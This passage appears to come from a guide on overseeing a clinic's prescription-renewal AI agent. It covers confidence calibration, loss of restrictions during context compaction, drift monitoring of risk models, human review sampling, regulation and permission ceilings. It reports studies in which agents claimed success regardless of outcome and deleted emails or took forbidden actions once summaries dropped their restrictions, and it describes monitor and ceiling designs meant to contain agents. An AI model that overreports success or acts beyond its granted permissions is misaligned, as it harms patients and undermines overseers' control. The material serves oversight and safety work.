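| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

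Asking Claude for its confidence during the task didn't help much. Its average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. If the clinic escalated requests when confidence dropped, it would mostly interrupt the agent at random.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates and brought them closer to the truth. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates equally for good and bad work, so the prompt made it less confident without helping it tell the two apart. These models are from late 2025, and a deployer would have to repeat the test on a current model.

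*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests a reason for such overconfidence. An agent working in business software almost always reported success, whether or not it had done the task correctly. The software returned an error when the agent's code was faulty, but usually accepted a poor business decision. The clinic's pharmacy link could likewise reject a badly formatted order but accept one for the wrong dose, and the agent might then report success.

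Researchers have tried to improve the estimate by using the whole run. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares taking the last, average or lowest confidence across the steps. Suppose an agent's confidence is 0.95 at nine steps and 0.30 when it chooses the patient record. The average is 0.885, and the last value is 0.95 if the doubtful step came earlier. Only the lowest value, 0.30, makes the doubt about a step that could ruin the task easy to see.

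In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculated 48 features from the probabilities the model gave to its own words during a run, including how these changed from step to step. They then used past runs to train a simple statistical model to predict success from these features. They measured calibration error by grouping runs with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and success rate. On HLE, a very hard set of questions, their method's error was 0.031, compared with 0.656 for the confidence the agent stated.

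That is a large improvement in calibration, but the AUC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. If an agent succeeds at 10% of its tasks, giving every run a 10% chance of success is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide which runs to escalate. The method did better on other tests, with an AUC of 0.752 on a set of simpler factual questions. However, it needs the word probabilities, which some suppliers don't provide.

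A model's internal activity may hold more information than its words. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained two kinds of predictor on the internal states of three small open models. In each of nine combinations of model and coding task, the better predictor beat both plain word probabilities and Zhang, Xiong and Wu's method. Its AUC ranged from 0.70 to 0.84, compared with that method's 0.58 to 0.80. Choosing the better predictor after seeing the results slightly inflates its scores. A clinic that rents a commercial model can't see its internal states, so only the supplier could build such a monitor.

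### Restrictions lost in summaries

An agent can also lose track of the conditions it is supposed to work under. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session nears that limit, the harness usually has a model summarise the work so far, then continues from the summary without the original text, a process developers call compaction. Suppose the clinic uses one session for a whole morning's requests, and at nine o'clock a clinician tells the agent to hold all renewals of one drug until she has read a safety notice. If a summary made at eleven lists the finished requests but omits her instruction, the agent may start renewing that drug again.

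In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) counted such losses in long programming tasks that came with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two, even though the harness's instructions were to keep the user's constraints. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7 rules on average, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5. Losses accumulate because, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, each summary starts from the previous one.

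In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of users' instructions about which features to build, but 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can work out what it was building from the files it has written, but those files may not show what it was told to leave alone. For two of the models, changing how often the harness summarised made little difference to task scores. A deployer who watched only the success rate could therefore fail to notice that instructions had been lost.

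Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested what an agent does after such a loss. They asked it to suggest emails to delete, but to delete none until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing without approval before the harness summarised the session. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the restriction. When the user repeated the restriction straight after the summary, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell to 13.

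*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a similar effect in seven models, though two were barely affected. No model broke the rules while it could still see the full text, but after the text was summarized once, the models broke them in 30% of runs. Summarizing increased violations far more for a company's own rules, such as a spending limit, than for general safety rules that models tend to follow without being told, and a clinic's conditions are mostly rules of its own.

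Violations rose by 33 to 50 percentage points when Chen put the rule in a user's message, the agent's memory or a tool's output, but didn't increase when the rule was in the system message. The system message is a set of standing instructions, which the harness didn't summarise.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, deliberately removed the restrictions from summaries, so their results show the effect of losing a restriction but not how often summaries lose one. Across ten kinds of work, including customer refunds and database management, agents given these summaries took an unauthorised action in 62% of 250 runs. They took none in 250 runs of the same tasks with the restrictions in place, and none when the summaries kept the restrictions.

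The simplest remedy is to store the restrictions separately and add them back after every summary. Wang and colleagues' version kept over 90% of the restrictions. But an agent can still ignore a rule it can read. In another of Ying and colleagues' experiments, agents with their restrictions intact took a forbidden action in 9.3% of runs where the software made one possible. When the software made forbidden actions impossible, there were no violations, even in runs without the restrictions.

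The code that checks the clinic's conditions should therefore read them from a file outside the agent's context, which the agent can't edit. The clinician's instruction belongs there too, as an entry in a list of drugs on hold. The harness can then compare each drafted order with the list and block a renewal of the drug she put on hold, even if the agent no longer has a record of her instruction.

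## Detecting slow change across many cases

A model can pass every check on individual requests and still get worse over several months, because no single case looks wrong. To find slow change, a deployer has to compare many predictions with actual outcomes and decide when the gap is too large to be due to chance.

### Good ranking, wrong risks

Researchers built models of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, using 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals, and tested them on admissions up to 2012. Van Calster and colleagues report that the c-statistic stayed near 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk. Over those years, the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, even though patients became older and more had a history of cancer or diabetes.

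More flexible models reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven types of model, including regressions, neural networks and random forests, on veterans' hospital admissions. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk but lost calibration. The neural networks and random forests drifted less than the regressions.

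EuroSCORE, the heart-surgery model, drifted much further. *Dynamic Trends in Cardiac Surgery* covers 317,292 operations in England and Wales between 2001 and 2011. The average predicted risk of death in hospital rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By the end, the model predicted about 2.7 deaths for each one that occurred. Its c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

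The predictions rose because the patients had more risk factors. Their average age went up, and simple bypass operations fell from 67.5% to 51.2% of the total. Mortality fell because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved, and the model had no input for that. The gap between predicted and actual mortality also grew within age groups, so an ageing population can't explain it. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* reports that, for patients aged 70 to 79, average predicted risk rose from 7.9% to 10.6% between 2002 and 2016, while mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%.

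The ranking held because better care lowered the risk for nearly everyone. Suppose three patients have predicted risks of 2%, 10% and 30%, and better care halves each patient's odds of death. Their true risks are now 1.0%, 5.3% and 17.6%. Every prediction is too high, but the patients are still in the right order, so the c-statistic doesn't change. The real improvement was somewhat uneven, but not enough to spoil the ranking. In *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) found that the effect of an urgent operation stayed about the same, while poor function of the heart's main pumping chamber came to add less risk than the original model assumed.

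The direction of drift matters for an agent's permissions. Suppose the clinic's agent escalates any request with a predicted risk of harm above 5%. If the true odds of harm have halved, it escalates some patients whose real risk is 2.6%, which wastes clinicians' time. If the odds have doubled, it renews tablets for some patients with a predicted risk of 4.9% and a real risk of 9.3%.

Some drift makes little difference to decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) followed models of delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at two German hospitals until 2021. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but net benefit, which weighs correctly flagged patients against false alarms, did not change significantly. It is therefore useful to check whether drift moves patients across the threshold for action.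 However, only about 1% to 2% of patients had delirium or sepsis, so the study could have missed a real change in net benefit. Eight of the paper's twelve authors worked for Dedalus, a supplier of hospital software.

### How many recent cases to compare

The simplest way to look for drift is to calculate the O:E ratio every month. At 400 requests a month and a 2% risk of harm, the clinic would expect eight patients to come to harm. By chance alone, the number could easily be anywhere from three to 14, so one month's ratio is very weak evidence about drift.

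Measuring calibration over a longer window of recent cases reduces noise but delays the detection of change. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for COVID-19 patients in New York City. The researchers checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, moved the window forward 500 patients at a time, and updated a model when its error passed a set limit. The updated models stayed better calibrated than the originals through later waves of the pandemic.

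The clinic would need five months to fill a window of 2,000 requests. It would expect 40 harms in that window, though the count would usually vary by chance between about 28 and 53. If the odds of harm doubled in the latest month, the window would contain about 48 harms, which is still within that range.

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used a method that sets the window automatically. It starts with a dynamic calibration curve, which uses the same equation as the calibration intercept (*a*) and slope (*b*) but updates both after every outcome.

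Suppose the curve starts at *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so that it agrees with the model, and the step size is 0.01. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, *a* rises by 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 if the event happens and falls by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 if it doesn't. If one in five of these patients has the event, the one rise cancels the four falls. If two in five have it, *a* rises by about 0.01 for every five patients until the curve reaches the new rate. The software adjusts *b* in a similar way and also varies the step size.

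The gap between the model's prediction and the curve estimates that patient's calibration error. A drift detector called Adwin (adaptive windowing) keeps a list of these errors in time order and tries splitting it at different points. If the average error is higher after a split than before it by more than chance would explain, Adwin raises an alarm and drops the older cases. The deployer can use the remaining cases to update the model.

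Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where Davis works, reports that the system was highly accurate in tests on simulated data. In a simulation, researchers know when the drift began, and the windows Adwin kept contained mostly cases from after that point.

In the surgical study, Davis and colleagues tested the system on real patients. They used 2013 data to build models of death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, then monitored the models on about 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023. The alarms led to two updates of the mortality model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model. All three models needed an update in 2014, the first year of monitoring, and four of the 12 updates came in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted surgery.

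The updates kept the mortality and pneumonia models calibrated but didn't restore their accuracy in sorting patients into high and low risk. The study also can't show how late the alarms were, because nobody knows exactly when drift began in the real data.

### A cumulative-sum chart

Dubey's monitor kept a running total of small warning signs across the steps of a single run. A cumulative-sum chart keeps a similar total across patients. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) presents a chart for monitoring calibration that needs only predictions and outcomes.

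The deployer first chooses a change worth detecting, such as a doubling of the odds of harm. For each case, the chart compares how likely the outcome would be if the odds had doubled with how likely it would be if the prediction were right. For a doubling, the score *W* and the running total *S* are:

$$W_t = \begin{cases} \ln 2 - \ln(1+p_t) & \text{if the patient is harmed} \\ -\ln(1+p_t) & \text{if not} \end{cases} \qquad S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + W_t)$$

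Here are six invented patients:

| Predicted risk | Harmed? | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | −0.095 | 0 |
| 5% | Yes | +0.644 | 0.644 |
| 20% | No | −0.182 | 0.462 |
| 10% | Yes | +0.598 | 1.060 |
| 2% | No | −0.020 | 1.040 |
| 30% | Yes | +0.431 | 1.471 |

Harm to a low-risk patient adds more to the total because it is more surprising. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of good results can't hide a later problem.

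Franck and colleagues recalculate the alarm limit after each case. They simulate thousands of outcomes as if the predictions were right and set the limit so that only a small share of the simulated totals exceed it. With this share at 0.5% and predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chart averaged 234 cases between false alarms. When the odds doubled, it took an average of 37 cases to raise an alarm, though one time in ten it took more than 76.

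They also tested the chart on software that tells pictures of vehicles from pictures of animals. They had trained the software without any planes or birds. The chart raised no alarm during 8,000 ordinary pictures, then raised one 47 pictures after planes and birds began to appear. That change was sudden and affected every new picture. A change at a clinic might affect only some patients, and an alarm would take longer.

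Rare outcomes also make the chart slower to detect a change. If every patient at the clinic had a predicted risk of 2% and the true odds doubled, the average case would contribute about a fifth as much evidence as in the simulation. The table gives approximate figures for a fixed-limit chart at such a clinic with 400 requests a month.

| Alarm limit | Average requests between false alarms | Average requests before a doubling is detected |
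|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 (2.5 months) | 170 (2 weeks) |
| 3 | 3,500 (9 months) | 300 (3 weeks) |
| 4 | 10,600 (2 years) | 440 (5 weeks) |
| 5 | 30,000 (6 years) | 570 (6 weeks) |

Raising the limit from 3 to 5 makes false alarms more than eight times rarer, while detection takes less than twice as long. The right limit depends on what the clinic does after an alarm. If an alarm only leads someone to look at the data, a false alarm every nine months is tolerable. If it stops the agent from acting alone, the clinic may prefer a higher limit, even though detection takes a few weeks longer.

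The chart has to start from a calibrated model. When Franck and colleagues gave it the image software's raw confidence scores, which were badly calibrated, the chart's total rose from the beginning. The deployer also has to choose which changes to look for, with separate charts for risks that are too high, too low or too extreme. Davis and colleagues used their earlier method, the dynamic curve, to monitor surgical models that were random forests, although Franck and colleagues write that the method appears to work only for logistic regression.

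### Tests that can be read at any time

Checking repeatedly creates false alarms. If a clinic runs a separate test every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. Managers who look at the results whenever they feel worried increase that chance.

An anytime-valid test limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often someone checks the results. One such test tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the model's predictions are too low. For a patient with a predicted risk of 10%, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1.818 if the patient is harmed and by 0.909 if not. If the true risk is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.818 + 0.9 × 0.909 = 1, so the bet is fair. A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20, so if the money reaches £20,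 the clinic has good reason to doubt the predictions.

These multipliers come from the cumulative-sum chart. The logarithm of the gambler's money is the sum of the chart's scores without the reset at zero, and £20 corresponds to a total of 3.0. The chart will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough, whereas the gambler has a 95% chance of never raising one.

But the anytime-valid test is slower to detect a change after a long good record. After 1,000 requests at the predicted risk of 2%, its total would typically be about −5.9. If the odds then doubled, the total would take about 1,200 requests to reach 3.0, compared with 440 for a test that started on the day of the change. A clinic could run a cumulative-sum chart to catch new problems quickly and use the anytime-valid test for stronger evidence that something is wrong. It could also start a new test each quarter, but each one would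 add its own chance of a false alarm.

### A few human labels and many machine labels

These tests require data on which cases went wrong. For much of an agent's work, only a clinician's review can establish that, and clinicians can't review everything. A second language model could review every case cheaply, but its judgments may be biased.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. In the simplest version, the estimated error rate is:

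$$\text{machine's rate on unchecked cases} + (\text{human rate} - \text{machine's rate on the human-checked cases})$$

Suppose a reviewing model flags errors in 6% of 1,000 renewals. In another 100, chosen at random, the model flags errors in 8% and clinicians find them in 5%. The model overstates the rate in that sample by three percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the error rate for the 1,000 renewals is 6% − 3% = 3%.

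The cases that clinicians check correct the reviewing model's bias, so the estimate is right on average even if the model is poor. A good model makes the estimate less noisy, and the method uses past cases to give a poor model's labels less weight. Clinicians have to check a random sample, because the correction would be wrong if they checked only the renewals that looked suspicious.

Zhang and colleagues then build an anytime-valid test on this estimate. It raises an alarm when the lowest plausible error rate since deployment exceeds the highest plausible rate in the original tests by more than a set tolerance. If the original rate could plausibly be as high as 3% and the clinic tolerates two more percentage points, the alarm sounds once the lowest plausible rate since deployment passes 5%.

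In one experiment, a monitor tracked the errors of a small language model that answered exam questions. At each step, the monitor received one question with its true answer and 15 without. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error since deployment passed the permitted level at step 280. A test that used only the true answers raised an alarm at about step 530. Adding labels from a reviewing model brought the alarm forward to about step 509 with the weakest reviewer and step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

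The improvement is modest. Even with GPT-4.1, the alarm came 250 steps after the harder questions began. Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since deployment, including the 200 good steps. The experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would make the alarm come later. In a separate test on images, a method that used no true labels never raised an alarm.

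### Outcomes that arrive late

Any method that uses outcomes has to wait for them. If the clinic's risk model predicts harm within three months, a chart that needs 440 outcomes will raise its alarm about four months after the change. By then, the agent will have handled more than 1,600 requests with a model that underestimates the risk.

Late outcomes can also cause false alarms. A clinic may hear about a harmed patient within days but can't confirm that a patient is unharmed until the three months are over. If it scores each case as soon as it learns the outcome, it counts harms before safe outcomes, and the risk appears to have risen. The clinic should score every case after the same length of time.

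The clinic can look for earlier outcomes, such as a kidney test four weeks after renewal. It can also have a clinician judge whether a renewal was appropriate, which takes a day rather than three months. That judgment can catch a wrong dose or a missed test result, but it won't show whether the predicted risks are right.

Other signals of change don't require outcome data. Guan and colleagues describe comparing a model's recent outputs with earlier ones, such as how often it gives each answer or how confident it is. A clinic could also count how many requests its check for unfamiliar cases rejects, as COMPOSER's developers suggested, and how many drafts its clinicians override.

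A sudden change in such counts can be enough reason to act. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, a hospital turned off its sepsis model. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues write that the model's alert rate had more than doubled, while Davis and colleagues report that the number of alerts rose 43%. Both figures could be right if the hospital had fewer patients. Staff could tell that the model was producing too many alerts to be useful without waiting for outcomes.

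Slow changes are easier to misread. Someone who tracked only EuroSCORE's predictions would have seen the average risk rise and might have concluded, correctly, that surgeons were operating on higher-risk patients. But they could not have learned from the predictions that fewer patients were dying. Override rates are as ambiguous as approval rates, and they can also rise just because a new clinician with different habits joins the practice.

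For a language model, the clinic can also rerun a fixed set of old requests every week. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 was given the same radiology exam twice, several months apart, and 25.5% of its answers differed. GPT-4 is an old model, and some of those changes may have been random. Running the set several times at the start would show how much the answers normally vary. Since the requests stay the same, a larger change later would suggest that the supplier had altered something. This test can't detect a change in the clinic's patients.

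### Small groups of patients

Good overall results can hide a problem in one group. Davis and colleagues compared how their surgical models performed by race and sex. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but further for Black patients. Updating the model helped both groups but didn't close the gap that had opened. Calibration got worse over time for men but stayed stable for women.

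A group can be monitored separately only if it has enough patients. The study had 1.7 million operations, but after dividing them by quarter and by group, the researchers could compare only Black and White patients because the other racial groups were too small.

Suppose the odds of harm at the clinic double for a group that makes up a tenth of patients. The overall rate of harm would rise from 2% to about 2.2%. That is closer to the normal rate than to a doubling, so the total on a chart set to detect a doubling would tend to fall. A separate chart for the group would work, but at 40 of these patients a month, it would take about 11 months to collect 440.

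The clinic could shorten this by pooling results with other practices that run the same agent, or by sending a larger share of the group's cases for human review. If neither gives enough evidence, the clinic has no good basis for assuming that the overall results apply to that group.

### When the model changes what happens

A model's predictions can look wrong because clinicians acted on them successfully. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of an event for each of 1,000 patients, so 200 events are expected. Clinicians treat all of the patients, which halves the risk, and only 100 have the event. The observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio is 0.50, and a monitor would report that the model badly overestimates risk.

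If the deployer then corrected the model to predict 10%, it could cause harm. If clinicians treat patients with a predicted risk above 15%, they would stop treating this group, and the number of events would go back to 200. Van Calster and colleagues explain that the original predictions describe what happens without the care the model prompts, which nobody observes once clinicians act on the predictions. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* describes the same problem with T-MACS, an early diagnosis algorithm whose use changes the mix of patients and the relation between inputs and outcomes.

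An observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio near 1 can hide a fault. If a model came to underestimate risk while the care it prompted got better at preventing events, the two changes could cancel out.

When the agent escalates a patient, clinicians at the clinic may lower the dose, which will prevent harm to some patients. The clinic should record what clinicians did after each escalation. It could then check the risk model on patients whose prescription stayed the same, but this comparison is also biased, because clinicians tend to leave a prescription unchanged when they think the patient is safe.

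While clinicians approve every renewal, the clinic can compare their decisions with the agent's. Once the agent renews prescriptions by itself, the clinic still learns which patients come to harm, but not what a clinician would have decided or whether that decision would have been better for the patient. Over time, all the recent evidence comes from the agent's own decisions.

The remedy is to keep sending a random sample of requests to people. The agent prepares its decision as usual, and ordinary code then picks, say, one request in 20. A clinician decides that request without seeing the agent's answer, and the clinician's decision takes effect. The agent shouldn't choose the sample or be able to predict which requests will be in it. The clinicians' decisions can also serve as the human labels for prediction-powered monitoring.

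At 400 requests a month, a 5% sample is 20 requests. If each takes ten minutes to review, the sample takes a little over three hours of a clinician's time a month, and some patients wait longer for their tablets. The slow build-up of evidence is a more serious limit, because a year of sampling gives only 240 decisions. Even if reviewers found no errors in them, an error rate of about 1.2% would still be plausible, as with Utah's 250 renewals.

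Comparing outcomes takes even longer. If 2% of patients came to harm under clinicians and 4% under the agent, the clinic would need roughly 420 patients in the sampled group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take 21 months. A 10% sample would take about half as long but would require sampling twice as many patients each month.

Sampling can't always solve the problem. For example, the clinic can't ethically withhold care that it believes high-risk patients need in order to learn what happens to them without treatment. It can randomly assign decisions to the agent or the clinician only while it has no strong reason to think that either is worse for the patient.

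### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, following a written post-market monitoring plan. Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. An agent that renews prescriptions would probably count as high-risk, because software that makes treatment decisions is generally a medical device.

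Under the Act, adopted in 2024, these duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A deployer should check the Act's current text for the date that applies to its system. The EU's separate medical device rules already require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

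In the United States, device manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Slow drift could easily go unreported under this rule, because each case on its own may not look like a malfunction. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift, but this request doesn't require any monitoring.

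The FDA also lets manufacturers submit a plan for future changes to a model along with the original application. Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond P-Values*, notes that the FDA's guidance on these plans recognises the need for continuing oversight but doesn't specify how to quantify safety over time. He proposes that regulators require regular evidence that calibration stays within set limits. In his simulated example, a model's AUC stays around 0.83 for a year while its average calibration error rises from 0.02 to 0.12. Reports that included only the AUC would not reveal this change.

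## Deciding how much the agent may do

The clinic can now check each request, follow the agent through a task and watch for slow change. It still has to decide which permission level to give the agent for each result. The right level depends on how often the agent makes serious errors, how much harm they do and how much it costs to catch them.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a review costs *c* and catches a fraction *d* of errors, and each error that gets through costs *L*. If the agent gets a proportion *r* of cases wrong, letting it act alone costs *rL* per case on average. With a review, the clinic pays *c* every time, plus (1 − *d*)*rL* for the errors the reviewer misses. Acting alone is cheaper when:

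$$rL < c + (1-d)\,rL \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r < \frac{c}{dL}$$

Suppose a review costs $5 of a clinician's time and catches 80% of errors, and an error costs $2,000 on average, including the harm to the patient. The agent should act alone only if it gets fewer than 5/(0.8 × 2,000), or about 0.31%, of cases wrong. The clinic would need roughly 960 cases without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is that low, nearly four times Utah's 250. At 400 requests a month, that would take about two and a half months.

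The limit is very sensitive to *L*, which is the hardest number to estimate because it averages many harmless errors with a few disastrous ones. If *L* is actually $20,000, the limit falls to 0.03% and the clinic needs about 9,600 clean cases, or two years of requests. Putting a price on harm to patients is also a moral judgment, so someone accountable for the clinic should choose the figure and record the reasons.

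Published versions of this rule make different assumptions about the reviewer. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) assumes the reviewer never makes a mistake. With the clinic's costs, the agent should then act only when it is at least 99.75% likely to be right. This works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated. If its confidence is one percentage point too high, it will act on cases with up to a 1.25% chance of error. At 1.25%, the expected loss from acting is $25, while a review costs $5. Kaddour and colleagues found agents overconfident by far more than one point, so the clinic should use measured error rates instead of the agent's confidence.

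*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives reviewed cases a fixed error rate, separate from the agent's. If clinicians' reviews always left 0.5% of cases wrong, review would be worthwhile only for an agent with an error rate above 0.75%. Review would add errors if the agent was wrong only 0.2% of the time.

Reviewers also get tired, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as escalated cases accumulate. If the clinic's reviewers caught only 40% of errors, the limit for acting alone would double to 0.63%, although the agent would be no better. This happens because the rule only compares acting alone with sending the case to a reviewer, so acting alone looks better when reviews get worse.

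A third option is for a clinician to handle the request without the agent. Suppose this takes $15 of the clinician's time, and clinicians make serious errors in 0.2% of cases, which adds $4. The average costs per request are then:

| Agent's error rate | Agent acts alone | Clinician approves the agent's draft | Clinician handles the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2.00 | $5.40 | $19.00 |
| 0.31% | $6.25 | $6.25 | $19.00 |
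| 1% | $20.00 | $9.00 | $19.00 |
| 5% | $100.00 | $25.00 | $19.00 |

Human approval is the cheapest option when the agent's error rate is between 0.31% and 3.5%. Above 3.5%, the clinic should stop using the agent for these requests. If reviewers are tired and catch 40% of errors, approval is cheapest only between about 0.63% and 1.2%, so a clinic with poor checking should stop using the agent at a lower error rate.

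*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that a clinic with too few reviewers should give them the cases where a review saves the most money. Reviewing a case with a 1% chance of a $2,000 error saves an average of $11 after the cost of the review, while reviewing one with a 0.5% chance of a $10,000 error saves $35. The second case should therefore be reviewed first, even though it is less likely to be wrong. With cases ranked this way, each additional review saves less than the one before. The ranking depends on how accurate the estimated error rates are.

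Errors can also spread when the agent builds on its own unchecked work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this spread in a similar cost formula, which assumes that a reviewed action does no harm. When the expected harm from an action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is 78%. When the expected harm is 80% of the review cost, the best share is 8%, and when it exceeds the review cost, the best share is zero. These figures are calculated using an assumed rate of spread, so they only illustrate the effect.

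### When nobody knows the error rate

The clinic has no error rate for the 82-year-old woman because it tested nobody over 75. Even if the rate in younger patients were 0.2%, low enough for the agent to act alone, using it for her would assume that her age doesn't affect the error rate, and the clinic doesn't know whether that is true.

A small chance that the agent is bad with older patients is enough reason for the clinic to require a review. Suppose the clinic thinks the rate for them is probably also 0.2% but might be 5%. The average cost depends on the expected rate, which passes 0.31% once the chance of the 5% rate exceeds about 2.3%. To skip the review, the clinic would have to be more than about 97.7% sure that the rate is 0.2%, and few people could honestly claim that about a group they had never tested.

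By the same reasoning, the 960 cases include a safety margin. If the clinic started by treating all error rates as equally likely, its expected error rate after *n* clean cases would be 1/(*n* + 2), which would fall to the limit after 318 cases. Requiring 95% confidence roughly triples that number. The margin is sensible for a standing permission because a mistake in granting it affects every later request.

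For the 82-year-old woman, the agent can still prepare a draft if the clinician checks her record as carefully as they would without one. This saves little time, but it lets the clinic start measuring how well the agent handles patients her age.

### From evidence to permission

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes software that recalculates an agent's permissions as conditions change. A test result counts as evidence only if it is valid, meaning authentic and still in date, and also applicable to the current situation. Evidence that passes both checks can support claims about the agent, such as "this model has been adequately tested". A policy then converts the supported claims into permissions, which can never exceed a ceiling set by the person or organisation the agent works for. In simplified notation:

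$$A = F(A_{\max},\, X,\, E^*,\, C,\, P), \qquad A \preceq A_{\max}$$

Here *A* is what the agent may do now, and $A_{\max}$ is the ceiling. *X* is the current state of the agent and its surroundings, *E*\* is the evidence that passes both checks, *C* is the set of claims it supports, and *P* is the policy. The symbol ⪯ means "no more permissive in any respect".

The clinic's policy lets the agent renew prescriptions for patients like the 60-year-old man, because the test results support the claim that it does so safely for them. The results can't support that claim for patients like the 82-year-old woman, so the agent may only make a proposal.

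Shajari built a prototype for an agent that trades shares. Its evidence included a past evaluation that applied only while the market was in a familiar state, the model was the tested version and the price data were no more than 30 seconds old. This evaluation supported two claims, one about the model and one about its trading strategy. A broader claim, that the agent could trade safely by itself, depended on those two and seven others, so it would fail if the evaluation stopped applying, even if the other seven still held.

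In the main test, the ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the policy allowed the agent to place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. The test then moved the market into an unfamiliar state without changing the agent. The evaluation was still valid but did not apply to the new state. The software cut the order limit to $1,000 and removed live trading, so the agent could only propose orders for a simulated account and needed a person's approval for anything further. When the market returned to its earlier state, the software restored live trading and the $10,000 limit.

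Another test applied a more risk-tolerant policy to the same evidence. Under this policy, the agent could still trade live by itself after the same market change, with a limit of $5,000 per order. The evidence showed that nobody had tested the agent in such a market, but whoever wrote the policy decided how much to risk in that situation.

Further tests checked whether permissions changed only when they should. Replacing the model with a less-tested one reduced the agent's permissions. Changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect, which matters because a system that restricted the agent after every change would soon be unusable. The software also refused actions that nobody had listed as permitted. The policy can also respond directly to events, for example by blocking all orders during a trading halt, whatever the evidence. The clinic could similarly block renewals of a recalled drug.

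All of these were scripted software tests in a single domain, with a simulated broker. Shajari designed the framework, wrote the program and chose the tests, and has applied for patents on related methods. The results show that the program followed its rules, but not whether a monitor would have noticed the market change, or how soon, because the test script signalled the change directly. Shajari didn't measure how often the system would restrict an agent needlessly, or compare it with a simpler, handwritten list of which changes should reduce which permissions. Such a list might be enough for the clinic.

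### A ceiling that no record can raise

Shajari's framework takes the ceiling as given. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, explain why it has to stay fixed while an agent learns and changes. In their model, when a user gives the agent permission, that grant sets a ceiling *B*, a starting set of permissions within it, and a list of the changes after which the permission still holds. The agent's permissions can shrink at any time but can grow only with specified evidence, and only within *B*.

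The theorem states that the agent can't cause any effect outside the ceiling, however it changes. It has four assumptions:

- Every action that matters passes through a monitor.
- The monitor's description of an action covers everything the action really does.
- All permissions, including any the agent passes to other agents, lie within a ceiling that a user set.
- The agent can't alter the monitor.

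The proof is a single chain. For an action *a* at time *t*, with permissions $P_t$:

$$\text{actual effects}(a) \subseteq \text{requested effects}(a) \subseteq P_t \subseteq B$$

The first step follows from the second assumption. The next holds because the monitor blocks any request outside the current permissions, and the last holds because those permissions lie within the ceiling. Every action passes through the monitor, so the chain applies to all of them.

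The proof is short, and almost all the difficulty lies in its assumptions. The second assumption would fail, for example, if the clinic's pharmacy link changed so that a single renewal also signed the patient up for automatic repeats. The monitor would approve a three-month supply, but the patient would get an unlimited one. The theorem also doesn't protect patients from bad decisions within the ceiling. If the clinic's ceiling allows renewals of four drugs at an unchanged dose, a faulty agent could still renew one of them for a patient who should have stopped taking it.

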